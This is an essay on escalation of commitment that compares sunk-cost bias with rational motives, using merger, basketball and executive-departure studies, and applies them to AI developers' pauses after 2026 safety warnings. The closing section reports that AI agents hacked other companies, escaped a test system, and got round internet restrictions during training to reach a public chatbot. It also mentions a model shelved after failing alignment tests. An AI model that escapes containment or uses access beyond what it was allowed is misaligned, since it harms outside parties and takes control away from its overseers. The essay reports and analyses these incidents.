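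Even careful founders may have considered only their own gains when deciding how much to spend. A company's willingness to spend billions on an AI system suggests that it expected to earn billions, but is no evidence that the system is safe for anyone else. Past spending is therefore no reason to discount a warning about danger to outsiders.

A company that has kept its original forecasts has little need to infer them from its spending. Its directors can look up what the founders expected and check which assumptions the warning contradicts. The memory theory is a poor defence of directors who could consult the forecasts but cite the size of the investment as evidence of the project's promise.

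### Past spending as self-control

Some economists argue that attention to past spending can help people finish worthwhile work. In *Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device* (2019), Hong, Huang and Zhao consider people with present bias, who give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. They may abandon a good project when the hard work begins. By making a costly commitment now, they can signal to their future selves that they expected the project to succeed.

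Suppose someone values everything in the future at half its worth. Tomorrow's work on a project will take 7 units of effort, and success will later bring a reward worth 20 units. If they believe the chance of success is 80 percent, they will do the work, because half the expected reward is 8. If they believe it is 40 percent, half the expected reward is only 4, and they will not. If they have forgotten which it was and consider the two equally likely, they will value the reward at 6 and give up.

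A deposit of 2 today solves the problem. Today, both the work and the reward are still in the future, so the project is worth 0.5 × (16 − 7) = 4.5 if the chance of success is 80 percent and 0.5 × (8 − 7) = 0.5 if it is 40 percent. The person would pay the deposit only in the first case. Tomorrow they can infer from having paid it that the project is promising, so they do the work.

Hong, Huang and Zhao describe an equilibrium in which people with higher sunk costs are more likely to continue, and their laboratory results were consistent with this. *Sunk Cost Bias and Time Inconsistency* also found in experiments that sunk costs could leave people better off by making them work harder.

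The device is useful when the main risk is giving up out of impatience. A warning is a different problem because it changes the value of the project itself. Someone who keeps working because of the deposit would be following a signal they sent before they knew about the danger.

### Sticking to a choice without a clear preference

Economists usually assume that people can rank any two options, even if only as equally good. Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie drop this assumption in *Choices without preferences* (2025). A company may be unable to say whether it prefers a reliable system or a fast one, yet not consider them equally good. They argue that in such cases it can be reasonable to stick with an earlier choice.

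Suppose project A scores 5 for reliability and 3 for speed, while project B scores 2 and 6. The company has no preference between them and switches from A to B. Then it is offered project C, which scores 4 and 2. It has no preference between B and C either, and switches again. Each switch seemed harmless, but C is worse than A on both measures. A company that switched only for a clear improvement would have kept A.

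*Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (Mandler, 2004) had already used incomplete preferences to explain why people keep what they have. Sher and colleagues tested this policy in computer simulations where two traders with the same incomplete preferences received the same 50 offers. When neither option was clearly better, one trader decided at random and the other declined to trade. The random trader often ended up with goods clearly worse than the other's, and had clearly better ones in only 0.24 percent of runs.

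A trader that treated past choices as precedents did about as well as the one that stayed put, as long as it remembered them. If it had a 10 percent chance of forgetting each precedent in every round, staying put was the better policy. This may make staying put attractive to organisations whose staff change often.

Sher and colleagues argue that reluctance to make arbitrary changes explains several patterns that psychologists usually attribute to loss aversion. In an experiment with 464 business students, those who imagined owning a university mug would sell it only for more than $11.23 on average, while those who imagined buying it would pay no more than $7.02. Other students imagined choosing between the mug and some money. They took the money if it was above $9.50 and the mug if the money was below $7.36, which also left a gap. Loss aversion is unlikely to explain this gap, because these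 students had no mug to lose. But it was only about half as wide as the gap between owners and buyers, and loss aversion may explain some of the difference.

The theory explains persistence better than it explains the sunk-cost effect, since the trader who keeps its goods would do so whatever it had paid for them. It also doesn't justify continuing when a warning makes one option clearly worse. If tests cut project A's reliability from 5 to 1, B is better on both counts and the company should switch.

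*No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025), published by Müller-Trede's business school, IESE, contrasts Concorde with the Lisa, a $10,000 computer that Apple launched in 1983. The Lisa failed commercially, but Apple used features of its interface in the Macintosh a year later. The contrast is easy to draw in hindsight. Apple also benefited from reusing what its engineers had learned, which the forward-looking rule would count as a remaining benefit.

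People may also value consistency for its own sake. *Rationalizing the Past* (Eyster, 2002) models someone who dislikes knowing that an earlier choice was wrong, and so acts in ways that would have made it right. This person keeps investing too much after investing too much, and too little after investing too little. This is closer to self-justification than to a forward-looking reason, because the person is trying to feel better about the past.

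### A mistake that only the manager can see

A manager who chose a project may learn that it is failing before the board does. Stopping it would reveal the mistake, but continuing might hide it for a while. Kanodia and colleagues used this incentive to explain escalation in 1989. *Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures* (Chulkov and Barron, 2021) extends their model to executives who can leave the company.

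The model has two types of executive, "smart" and "dumb", and at first nobody, including the executives themselves, knows who is which. Smart executives are more likely to choose good projects. Employers use an executive's decision to continue or stop a project to estimate the probability that the executive is smart, and set pay accordingly.

Suppose half of all executives are smart. Smart ones choose a good project 80 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. All of them continue their good projects and half of their bad ones. Smart executives therefore continue 90 percent of their projects and the others 75 percent. The probability that an executive is smart is then

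after continuing: 0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.55

after stopping: 0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.29

If pay is proportional to this probability, an executive who stops a bad project earns about 48 percent less than one who continues it, even though the company needs the project stopped.

The truth about the project comes out eventually, and the company can then penalise an executive who is still there. An executive who has already left avoids the penalty and is hard to tell apart from people who left for other reasons, such as illness. Employers know that some people leave to escape a failure, so the model predicts that leaving slightly damages the reputation of everyone who leaves. For an executive with a failing project, leaving may still be better than staying.

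The mechanism depends on the manager knowing more than the board, which economists call information asymmetry. *The role of information asymmetry in escalation phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) reports an experiment in which this asymmetry played a key role in when people escalated. This suggests that the incentive to continue should be stronger after a worrying internal test than after a public accident, because continuing cannot hide an error that everyone has already seen. But an AI developer's managers may still know better than the board or the public how serious an accident was, so publicity does not remove the incentive completely.

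### Chief executives who leave before the bad news

Chulkov and Barron looked for signs of this behaviour in data on 3,061 American companies from 1992 to 2017. They found 3,596 chief executive departures. Of these, 127 followed illness or death and 2,015 were planned successions. The other 1,454 were unplanned, and consisted of resignations, dismissals and retirements before the age of 60.

The usual explanation for a chief executive's unplanned departure is that the company reported poor results and the executive then lost the job. If so, departures should come after the report. If executives leave to escape failures that only they know about, departures should come before the company publishes that year's results.

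Chulkov and Barron found the second pattern. In the year a chief executive left unexpectedly, the company's return on assets was 4.3 percentage points lower relative to its industry, after adjustment for lasting differences between firms. Those results became public only after the year had ended. Companies were also more likely to begin reporting discontinued operations, meaning parts of the business they were closing or selling. Neither measure changed significantly around planned successions or departures caused by illness or death.

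This timing fits the model, but the study did not measure whether any executive had knowingly continued a failing project. Directors also see internal figures during the year and may force an executive out before publication. A sudden departure can disrupt a company and lower its returns. A new chief executive may close divisions simply to pursue a different strategy.

Evidence on what the executives did next is mixed. About 13 percent of those who resigned later held a top job at another company in the data, compared with 3.8 percent of those who were fired. Those who resigned and reappeared earned on average 86 percent more at the new firm. But this figure covers only people who found another top job, and they may have left because someone offered them one. Most of the unplanned departures, 886 of 1,454, were early retirements. Only 2.7 percent of retirements led to another top job in the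 data, which excludes private and foreign companies. An executive who does not plan to work again has less reason to protect their market value, so the model may not explain most of these departures.

### Trust in people who persist

Managers may also gain a good reputation by continuing openly. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) took up this idea in *Staying the Course* after executives in their courses defended their own decisions to persist. The executives argued that abandoning a commitment does political damage that textbook models leave out, especially in diplomacy. *Staying the Course* reports three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants.

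In the first study, participants read about a chief executive who had completed 90 percent of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Participants told that the executive finished the product rated the executive higher for integrity and benevolence than those told that the executive stopped. The difference in perceived ability was smaller and not statistically significant. Participants also rated the executive who finished as more humorous, so part of the effect may be a general favourable impression.

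In the second experiment, participants received a small bonus payment and could send any part of it to a person who had supposedly faced the same decision. The experimenters tripled the amount sent. Participants sent an average of 60 percent of the bonus to someone who had finished the product and 47 percent to someone who had stopped. Those who had finished received 29 percent more, based on the unrounded figures.

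The third experiment tested whether people who persist deserve this trust. Participants made the product decision themselves and then decided how much of any tripled money they would return. Those who had escalated returned 35 percent on average, and the others returned 31 percent. On these averages, a dollar sent to someone who had escalated would bring back $1.05, compared with 93 cents from someone who had stopped. Observers were therefore right to trust people who had escalated slightly more.

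The odds of escalating were 1.05 times as high when people knew that the observer would see their choice as when they chose in private, a difference well within the range of chance. If they escalated to win trust, they should have done so more often in public, so this result counts against the idea that they were calculating the effect on their reputation.

Dorison and colleagues suggest that people have internalised how others will judge them, and so act as if they were being watched even when they are not. They did not test this explanation, and people who escalated in private may also have disliked waste or wanted to finish what they had started. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect of being watched, with odds up to 1.32 times as high. The researchers also excluded 43 percent of the people recruited for this experiment, mostly for misunderstanding the instructions.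 The sums at stake in both money experiments were small.

These experiments are also limited because the product was merely inferior. Observers who see a chief executive as loyal for finishing an unprofitable product might think it reckless to finish a dangerous one. An AI developer that continues after evidence that its system could hurt people may therefore not gain the extra trust.

### Whose reputation is at stake

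When a company would lose customers or partners by stopping, it should count protecting its reputation as a benefit of continuing. A manager's personal reputation is a reason for the manager to continue, but not for the company, which may still spend a great deal protecting it.

In the earlier example, the project's expected earnings have fallen to 22, so the company loses 3 by continuing. If stopping would reduce the manager's career prospects by 4, a manager who gives those prospects and the company's profit equal weight will continue anyway.

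An outsider who sees only one decision cannot tell this manager from one with sunk-cost bias. The company has spent 80, so a manager with no career worries but a κ of 0.05, meaning discomfort worth five cents for each dollar already spent, would also feel discomfort worth 4 at stopping.

If the company had spent only 8, the biased manager's discomfort would fall to 0.4 and that manager would stop. The manager worried about their career might still continue, because in the model of smart and dumb executives, stopping reveals a bad choice however little it cost. This difference is less useful for telling the two managers apart if boards punish expensive mistakes more severely, since career damage would then also rise with past spending.

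A better way to tell them apart is to see whether the manager persists when the board gets the bad news at the same time. Continuing would no longer hide the mistake, so the manager worried about their career would have much less reason to persist, but the biased manager would feel the loss of the 80 just as strongly.

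## What studies of firms show about bias and incentives

Researchers cannot identify sunk-cost bias just from what companies spent and what they did next, because companies that spend more usually expected more in return. Suppose one firm expects a business to be worth 100 and pays 80 for it, while another expects a similar business to be worth 50 and pays 40. Bad news then lowers both estimates by 30, to 70 and 20. If each firm could sell its business for 45, only the second would sell, so the firm that spent twice as much keeps its business even though neither has made a mistake.

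A clean test of sunk-cost bias needs the cost to change by chance after the firm has committed. If a lottery set the price beforehand, only the more optimistic firms would accept a high one, and their optimism could explain why they carried on. Economists have found a few suitable settings among consumers, such as bidders in auctions and car owners in Singapore. Guenzel found one among companies, in mergers that the buyer pays for with its own shares.

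### A price that changes after signing

Many of these merger contracts fix the number of shares the buyer will hand over. On average, 105 days pass between signing and completion, during which the cost of the deal changes with the buyer's share price. Suppose a company agrees to pay one million shares when they trade at $100. If a general rise in the stock market lifts them to $108 by completion, the acquisition costs $108 million instead of $100 million.

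A buyer's share price can also move because investors have changed their minds about the merger. Guenzel therefore used only movements in the whole stock market, minus the growth that investors normally expect and adjusted for how strongly the buyer's industry follows the market. He then scaled the result to the size of the buyer:

cost change = market-driven return × fraction paid in shares × (deal value / buyer's market value)

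If a deal is worth 15 percent of the buyer and paid for entirely in shares, a market-driven return of 8.5 percent raises its cost by about 1.3 percent of the buyer's value. That is roughly the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of cost changes in Guenzel's data.

Guenzel's data cover acquisitions by listed American companies between 1980 and 2016. He found 279 share-for-share deals in which the buyer later sold the whole acquired business, and matched each with a similar deal that had not ended in a sale. The median price was $99 million. He compared deals from the same year for which the market moved differently after signing.

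An increase in cost from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowered the rate at which companies later sold the business. The rate fell by 8 to 9 percent, which means 91 or 92 sales instead of 100. Managers who considered only future costs and returns would not have responded to the extra cost.

A rising market might affect later sales of acquired businesses in ways other than through the price paid, for instance by raising a business's value. Guenzel checked this with two placebo tests, using market movements that could have had such side effects but did not change what the buyer paid. The first test used movements just after completion, which had no detectable effect on later sales, and the estimates pointed slightly in the opposite direction. The second used deals whose contracts fixed the price in dollars and adjusted the number of shares instead. Market movements between signing and completion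 did not predict later sales of these businesses either. The second test is the closer comparison because it covers the same stage of a merger, but it relies on only 91 deals and could have missed a modest effect.

Neither test can rule out that a higher price changed the buyer, for example by making it less able to invest. However, paying in shares does not directly use up cash, and the result held when Guenzel adjusted for the buyer's debt, performance and access to finance. Selection could still have skewed the estimate if less hopeful buyers had pulled out of deals that became more expensive. But only about 10 percent of share-funded deals collapse after signing, and they seldom do so after the market has risen. The estimate also barely changed when Guenzel dropped the deals most likely to collapse.

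Most sales were at prices very different from what the companies had paid. If companies had also delayed sales to get back what they had paid, many sales should have been at about that price.

### Which companies held on

The table shows how much the same cost increase reduced the rate of sale in different groups. The figures for chief executives come only from businesses that the buyer eventually sold.

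| Group | Reduction in the rate of sale |
|---|---|
| All acquisitions | 8 to 9 percent |
| Chief executive who made the deal still in office | 13 percent |
| A new chief executive in office | 7 percent |
| Firms with ample finance | 13 percent |
| Firms short of finance | 6 percent |

The comparison between chief executives is the best evidence of a bias in particular people. A successor takes over the same business in the same industry, so business and industry conditions do not easily explain why the effect weakened by 30 to 50 percent under a successor, depending on the calculation. The 7 percent effect that remained was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It may remain because some new chief executives share the bias, or because directors who approved the original deal are still defending it.

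A company that is short of money may have to sell a failing business, whatever its chief executive feels about the purchase price. This could explain why the effect was about half as large in such firms. If so, the bias would last longer in firms with plenty of funding.

Career worries are harder to rule out. In the reputation models, managers continue a bad project to hide their poor judgement, but a chance movement in the stock market doesn't reflect a manager's judgement. A board that is itself prone to sunk-cost bias might still blame a chief executive more for selling at a large loss, and the chief executive might delay the sale to avoid that blame. If so, younger chief executives should respond most strongly, because they have more of their careers ahead of them. Guenzel found no sign that they did. This counts against the explanation but doesn't disprove it, because age is only a rough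 measure of career worries.

The effect was larger in smaller companies. Among chief executives who had made the deal themselves, the reduction was 16.1 percent in the smallest quarter of companies and still 8.2 percent in the largest, though these groups were small. Guenzel treats size as a rough guide to sophistication, since larger companies tend to attract more capable executives, but smaller companies might also have weaker boards.

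The amount companies lose by holding on is unclear. Guenzel lacked detailed figures on what the acquired businesses earned, and he did not know the price for about a third of the sales. He estimated that companies whose acquisition costs had risen by chance sold the businesses an average of 87 days later than they otherwise would have, with a median delay of 38 days. During the delay, their shares underperformed their industry by 3.9 percent. But poor performance may itself have prompted the sale, and a company cannot sell until it finds a buyer.

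The study also provides no direct evidence about safety warnings. The chief executives were deciding whether to keep a business, usually on commercial grounds. Learning that a product could injure people raises legal and moral concerns, which might overcome the bias or make the product's makers want even more to believe they had been right. Keeping a business also differs from spending more to finish a project, although both can mean passing up a better use of the money.

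### Basketball players picked early

A study of professional basketball was for years the best-known evidence of escalation outside the laboratory. In the annual National Basketball Association (NBA) draft, teams take turns choosing new players. An early pick is a larger investment, because the team gives up the chance to choose someone else and usually pays the player a higher salary. In 1995 Staw and Hoang reported that players picked early spent more time on court than their performance justified. For each place higher in the draft, players got about 23 more minutes in their second season and 14 more in their fifth. Early picks also stayed in the league longer, and their teams were less likely to trade them.

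Teams might have had good reasons for this. The weakest teams generally choose first, so an early pick often has poor substitutes. Scouts who ranked a player highly may have noticed qualities that match statistics miss. A famous newcomer can also sell tickets, even when playing badly.

Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the study with 229 players drafted between 1986 and 1991. They expected that draft position would no longer predict playing time once they controlled for each player's substitutes and an expert's pre-draft ranking of the players, but it still did.

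They then tested whether draft position affected playing time beyond what it revealed about a player's ability. They used draft position and past statistics to predict each player's performance, then compared playing time among players with the same predicted performance. Draft position still had an effect, but it was about half as large as before. Being picked one place earlier brought 14 extra minutes over the second season but only 2 over the fifth, and the effect was statistically significant only in the second and third seasons.

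Camerer and Weber concluded that some irrational escalation remained but acknowledged that its source was unclear. Teams may simply have been too optimistic about the players they chose and slow to change their minds. Such optimism is likely in a draft, since the team that most overrates a player is often the one that picks him. Coaches may have given early picks more time on court to find out how good they were, a forward-looking reason that would matter less each season. The final analysis also did not adjust for players' popularity with fans.

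Trades offered another test, because a player's new team has no past pick to justify. His draft position should therefore matter less after he moves. Camerer and Weber included this possibility in their analysis, but it did not help explain the effect. The basketball evidence is therefore less convincing than Guenzel's, which shows the effect clearly weakening when somebody else takes over the decision.

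One advantage of basketball as a test of bias is that several of the usual incentives to escalate are weak there. Everyone can see how a player performs in each game, and general managers work closely with team owners, so the managers have little chance to hide a mistake. A team also gains nothing by copying rivals that overuse disappointing players.

### New managers and old decisions

If people cling to their own past choices, their successors should be more willing to reverse those choices. Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions*, found that companies that changed their chief executive became more likely to sell an earlier acquisition at a loss, or to sell one that the press considered unprofitable. The increase was about the same whether the old chief executive had resigned or had apparently retired at 65.

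The result for retirements matters because a board may force out a chief executive in order to change strategy, but that explanation is less likely when the chief executive retires at the normal age. A new chief executive may still know different things about the business or be less hopeful about it. Weisbach considered the results consistent with several theories in which managers pursue their own interests at the company's expense. For example, a departing chief executive may have enjoyed running a larger company and never have cared about recovering the purchase price.

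Later work by Pan, Wang and Weisbach also favours a governance explanation. They found that investment and disinvestment follow cycles linked to a chief executive's time in office, including when the previous one left because of death, illness or retirement. They found no evidence that changes in executives' skill or productivity shocks caused the cycles, and pointed instead to governance inside the company, such as the chief executive's control of the board. Weak governance would let an executive persist whether the motive was bias or self-interest.

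Guenzel avoids part of this problem by asking only whether a chance increase in the purchase price influences the chief executive who made the acquisition more than a successor. New chief executives may sell more acquisitions for many reasons, but those reasons would not explain this difference.

Mutual funds show a similar pattern. *Inheriting Losers* (Jin and Scherbina, 2011) found that new managers who took over a fund sold its worst recent performers at a higher rate than its other holdings. This held after adjusting for how continuing managers were trading the same shares at the time. The pattern was stronger when the new manager came from outside the firm.

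Jin and Scherbina say that managers who hold on to losing shares may be unable to ignore past losses, or may be protecting their careers by not admitting a mistake. Such managers may also still believe in their reasons for buying the shares. Selling these shares improved the funds' performance, so if the old managers were relying on private information, it was probably not very good. But selling would also have improved performance if the old managers were mistakenly optimistic or were deliberately hiding a bad choice.

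Differences of opinion could explain the results of several other field studies. Camerer and Weber describe one in which supervisors' ratings of employees depended on whether they had hired them, and another in which founders invested more in their businesses than entrepreneurs who had bought theirs. Supervisors presumably thought well of the people they hired, and founders may be more hopeful than buyers. If they are slow to change their minds, these earlier opinions will continue to influence their decisions, whether or not they care about what they have already spent.

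Even candid explanations from investors can be ambiguous. Guenzel quotes two venture capitalists from interviews that Isin Guler published in 2007. One said, "the more money that goes in, we are less likely to walk away." The other described further investments mainly as a way to protect the first. The first remark sounds like sunk-cost bias, but it could also be rational, because later rounds of funding tend to go to companies that are closer to success. Protecting an earlier investment is reasonable if the new money will raise the value of the old shares by more than the amount invested.

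### Four kinds of cause

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of the many causes that researchers had proposed for escalation over more than 35 years. Management scholars often divide these causes into four kinds: the economics of the project, the psychology of the people deciding, social pressure and the structure of the organisation. Each kind includes some causes that concern expected returns and others that concern the past, so the division between economic and other causes does not match the one between rational continuation and bias.

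| Kind of cause | Concerns expected returns | Concerns the past |
|---|---|---|
| Project economics | The remaining cost, or what the project will earn | The amount already spent |
| Psychology | Optimism about the result | A wish to justify the first decision |
| Social pressure | Partners who may leave if the project stops | Anger at a rival over earlier moves |
| Organisation | Jobs and budgets that will end with the project | The person who began the project also decides whether to end it |

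Some of the expected returns in the table go to a manager or department rather than the company. Optimism also belongs in the middle column, even when it is unjustified, because it is still a forecast. The average effects of "psychological causes" and "project causes" would therefore not measure sunk-cost bias and rational continuation, respectively.

A well-known auction game shows how social pressure and economics combine. Players bid for a dollar, and all of them must pay what they bid, even if they lose. Suppose a player has offered 90 cents and a rival has offered a dollar. Raising the bid to $1.10 costs the player another 20 cents and wins the dollar if the rival gives up, so the raise is worthwhile if the chance of that is more than 20 percent. The rival can reason the same way about the next bid. Camerer and Weber note that winning bids often reach many times a dollar. They suggest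 that players also become angry with each other and begin to value hurting their opponent. An observer who sees only the bids cannot tell how much of the bidding comes from calculation and how much from anger.

Research on computer projects also finds a mixture of bias and incentives. Keil et al. (2000) estimated that 30 to 40 percent of all information-system projects show some degree of escalation. They took possible causes from four theories, including self-justification, prospect theory and the conflict of interest between managers and owners, and found that measures based on all four helped to distinguish the projects that escalated. Those projects also had worse results and larger overruns. This does not prove that continuing was wrong, because troubled projects tend to do worse than others even when finishing them is the best remaining choice.

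*Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, by Desai and Chulkov, reviews the theories used to explain escalation in management information systems projects and sorts the causes into two models, rational and irrational escalation. The division is useful because the same overrun can fit either model. To choose between them, an investigator needs to know what the managers expected and what they personally stood to lose, but project records often leave this out.

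### Concorde and the case for incentives

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* that the most convincing examples of sunk-cost bias come from organisations, and that causes such as competition probably explain them better than psychology does. A project that is a waste for a country may still benefit the officials and politicians who control it. They do not pay for it themselves, and so many people share responsibility that no one has much reason to stop.

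Branwen's main example is Concorde, which Britain and France built under a treaty. According to a Wikipedia summary that Branwen quotes, the British government privately regarded the aircraft as a commercial disaster that it should never have started. The government almost cancelled the project, but political and legal obstacles prevented either country from leaving. Under the treaty, a government thinking of pulling out had to consider its obligations to the other as well as the remaining cost.

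Suppose, with invented figures, that finishing the aircraft would cost each government 100 more than it would get back, and that a government withdrawing alone would have to pay the other 150 in compensation. Each government would then lose 50 less by continuing than by withdrawing alone. If both agreed to cancel, neither would pay compensation and each would save 100. The treaty could explain why neither government withdrew alone, but not why they failed to cancel the project together. Branwen points to the coalitions of politicians and bureaucrats who benefited at each stage to explain that failure.

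Sunk-cost bias could also explain the failure to agree. The government's private opinion of Concorde suggests it was not too optimistic, but people can know that a project will lose money and still find it painful to write off what they have spent. Guenzel cites Concorde as a well-known example of this. However, money, national pride, jobs and legal obligations all favored continuing, so we cannot tell from this case alone which of them mattered most.

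Branwen also doubts that organisations would do better by trying harder to avoid sunk costs. A government that cancelled projects readily might become unable to finish anything, and later managers may not understand why their predecessors began a project. When one bank tried to stop its loan officers from escalating their commitment, some evaded the new rules, although the results seem to have improved overall. Branwen wants critics to show that sunk-cost behaviour does harm instead of assuming it. The mutual-fund study gives some evidence of harm, because performance improved when new managers sold the losing investments. Guenzel's estimate of poor share performance before a delayed sale is weaker evidence.

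Guenzel's main result is a stronger objection to Branwen's account. A rise in the stock market after signing does not create a treaty obligation, bring a rival closer to winning, or reduce the remaining work, so an explanation based only on these incentives would predict no effect on later sales. Branwen could reply that a chief executive has an incentive to avoid the judgement of a board that dislikes large losses, but then the bias would still exist within the company, among the directors instead of the chief executive.

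Guenzel looked for cost changes that had nothing to do with a company's prospects, so his method removes the incentives Branwen emphasises. It can show that bias exists, but not how often bias is the main reason for escalation.

### How far the sizes can be compared

Guenzel's estimates allow a limited comparison between the effects of past costs and current conditions. Companies sold acquired businesses at a rate close to 50 percent higher when the business's industry was in financial distress. A fall of 10 percentage points in the buyer's own yearly share return raised the rate by about 5 percent. On these figures, a cost increase across the middle half of the range lowered the rate about as much as a share return 17 percentage points higher. The cost increase would have to be about five times as large to cancel the effect of industry distress.

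Distress therefore mattered more than a typical unlucky increase in the price. But that increase was only about 1.3 percent of the buyer's value, and the full purchase price could be many times larger than the increase. If the effect scaled in the same way for larger sums, a sunk cost equal to 10 percent of the buyer's value would reduce the rate of sale by 48 percent. Most of the cost changes in the data were far smaller than that, so nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing or levels off.

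The influences Branwen has in mind are even harder to put on this scale. Industry distress changes what a business is worth to its owner, whereas a treaty penalty or a manager's fear of dismissal changes what the decision-maker stands to lose by stopping. None of these field studies measures both those pressures and a random change in past spending within the same set of decisions. The basketball effect is measured in minutes on court, which cannot be converted into a rate of sale.

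Bias and incentives both operate in organisations, but the evidence does not establish which usually has the larger effect. Guenzel's study gives good reason to expect some bias in a chief executive who made the original commitment, especially at a company with plenty of money. Incentives could easily outweigh that bias when a rival is close behind or stopping would bring a large penalty. The strength of those incentives has to be judged from the details of the case, such as the contract terms and who would lose by stopping.

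## What AI developers' decisions after warnings reveal

In Guenzel's study, the cost of some mergers changed by chance. Nobody has seen this happen to an AI developer's past costs, so the evidence for why a developer carries on after a warning has to be less direct. The table shows what each of four explanations predicts.

| Explanation | What persistence depends on | If rivals had to stop too | If a newcomer received the project free of charge |
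|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk-cost bias | How much the developer has spent, and whether the people who began the project still run it | The developer would be no more willing to stop | The newcomer would stop |
| Competition | How close rivals are and what they are likely to do | The developer would be more willing to stop | The newcomer would continue while rivals did |
| Reputation | Who is watching and what they already know | Little would change unless observers thought differently | The newcomer would have no mistake to hide, but might protect the company's name |
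| Option value | A test with a date and a result that would end the project | Waiting would cost less, so pauses could be longer | The newcomer would run the same test |

In the last column, a hypothetical newcomer receives the unfinished model, the staff and the chips without paying for them. The newcomer faces the same rivals and takes over the same contracts, because any owner who stopped the project would owe the cancellation fees. If the newcomer would carry on, the developer has enough reason to continue even without any attachment to past spending. But the newcomer's choice shows only what is best for the owner. A newcomer who expected to profit from a dangerous system might also continue, and do just as much harm to other people.

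The best-documented decisions of 2026 were mostly short pauses, which are weak evidence for choosing between sunk-cost bias and rational continuation. If a biased manager feels abandoning a project as a loss of 8, a pause with a 5 percent chance of ending in abandonment feels like a loss of only 0.4, which the manager might accept. A developer worried about competition might also accept a short pause, because a rival with a 10 percent chance each month of taking the market has about a 5 percent chance of taking it in two weeks. A pause of many months, or a decision to write off something expensive, would be a harder test of both motives.

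### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI made three decisions to stop or hold something back in the summer and autumn of 2026, and its closest rival, Anthropic, made one.

| Decision | Warning | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Agents hacked other companies, and a new model showed strong hacking ability | Some training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
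| OpenAI, September | An agent got round internet restrictions during training | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Poor results in alignment tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A successor came out in mid-November |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No particular incident, according to its chief executive | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, to January |

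OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did after its agents escaped from a test system in July. The company first stopped models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then examined each workload before letting it resume. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it checked the models' behaviour in smaller runs.

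OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no figure for them. It does say that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the paused chips stood idle, two weeks of pause would waste as much computing power as ten weeks of monitoring the same activity would use. The monitoring is better evidence than the pause of how much OpenAI will give up for caution, because the monitoring continues. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether.

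OpenAI stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong and restarted them as it fixed them, as a developer weighing future costs and benefits would. Yet the run it held back longest was one it had not begun, and had presumably spent the least on, while it resumed training the models meant for release after two weeks. Sunk-cost bias predicts this order, but so does weighing only future costs and benefits, because a nearly finished model costs less to complete.

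By early September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the model whose hacking abilities it had judged potentially critical on 7 August. A newcomer given Astra for free would probably have released it too. Demand was so heavy that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The August episode is slight evidence for forward-looking repair over sunk-cost bias.

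Reputation may also have played a part. Outsiders already knew about the July incident because the agents had hacked other companies, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has reason to show it is in control. But Anthropic faced the same investors and said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Wanting to impress investors can't by itself explain both decisions. Anthropic made its statement four days before OpenAI's announcement, so it was not refusing to match a rival's pause.

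The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. This was the second containment failure in about two months, and it came after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause lasted 11 days, and frontier training then resumed without live internet access. OpenAI continued the project but changed its method by removing live access, whereas a company clinging to a failing method would have patched the same controls again.

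OpenAI's September pause is evidence against the claim that no company can stop alone. Siddiqui reported on 11 September that Sam Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, and that agreement might be difficult. Nine days later OpenAI paused without announcing an agreement. It has since said that the pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

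That cost may have been small, because OpenAI was short of computing power for its customers, and chips that are not training a model can often serve subscribers instead. It is not known whether OpenAI reassigned its chips this way. If it reopened subscriptions during the pause and closed them again afterwards, that would suggest that revenue from subscribers offset part of the cost.

It is also unclear how much concern for its public image influenced OpenAI's decision to pause. IANS reported the pause a week after it began. If the public first learned of it then, OpenAI had stopped before outsiders could pressure it, although it may have expected the news to come out.

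The option-value explanation only partly fits. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation, as a goal to work towards. OpenAI ended the pause three days later. A developer preserving an option would also say which result would have kept the training paused.

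### A finished model that OpenAI held back

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This decision is the most useful of the four for testing sunk-cost bias because OpenAI had presumably already paid for most of the training, and releasing the model would have cost comparatively little.

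A decision to stop puts an upper limit on κ, the strength of the bias. In Guenzel's model, a biased manager stops only when continuing would lose more than κS, the discomfort of giving up what the company has spent, S. Suppose OpenAI had spent 80 on the AI model, and releasing it would have left the company 4 worse off than holding it back, after counting lawsuits and lost customers. Shelving it would have shown that κ was below 4/80, or 0.05. If releasing it would have left OpenAI 40 worse off, the limit would be 0.5, which rules out only an extreme bias.

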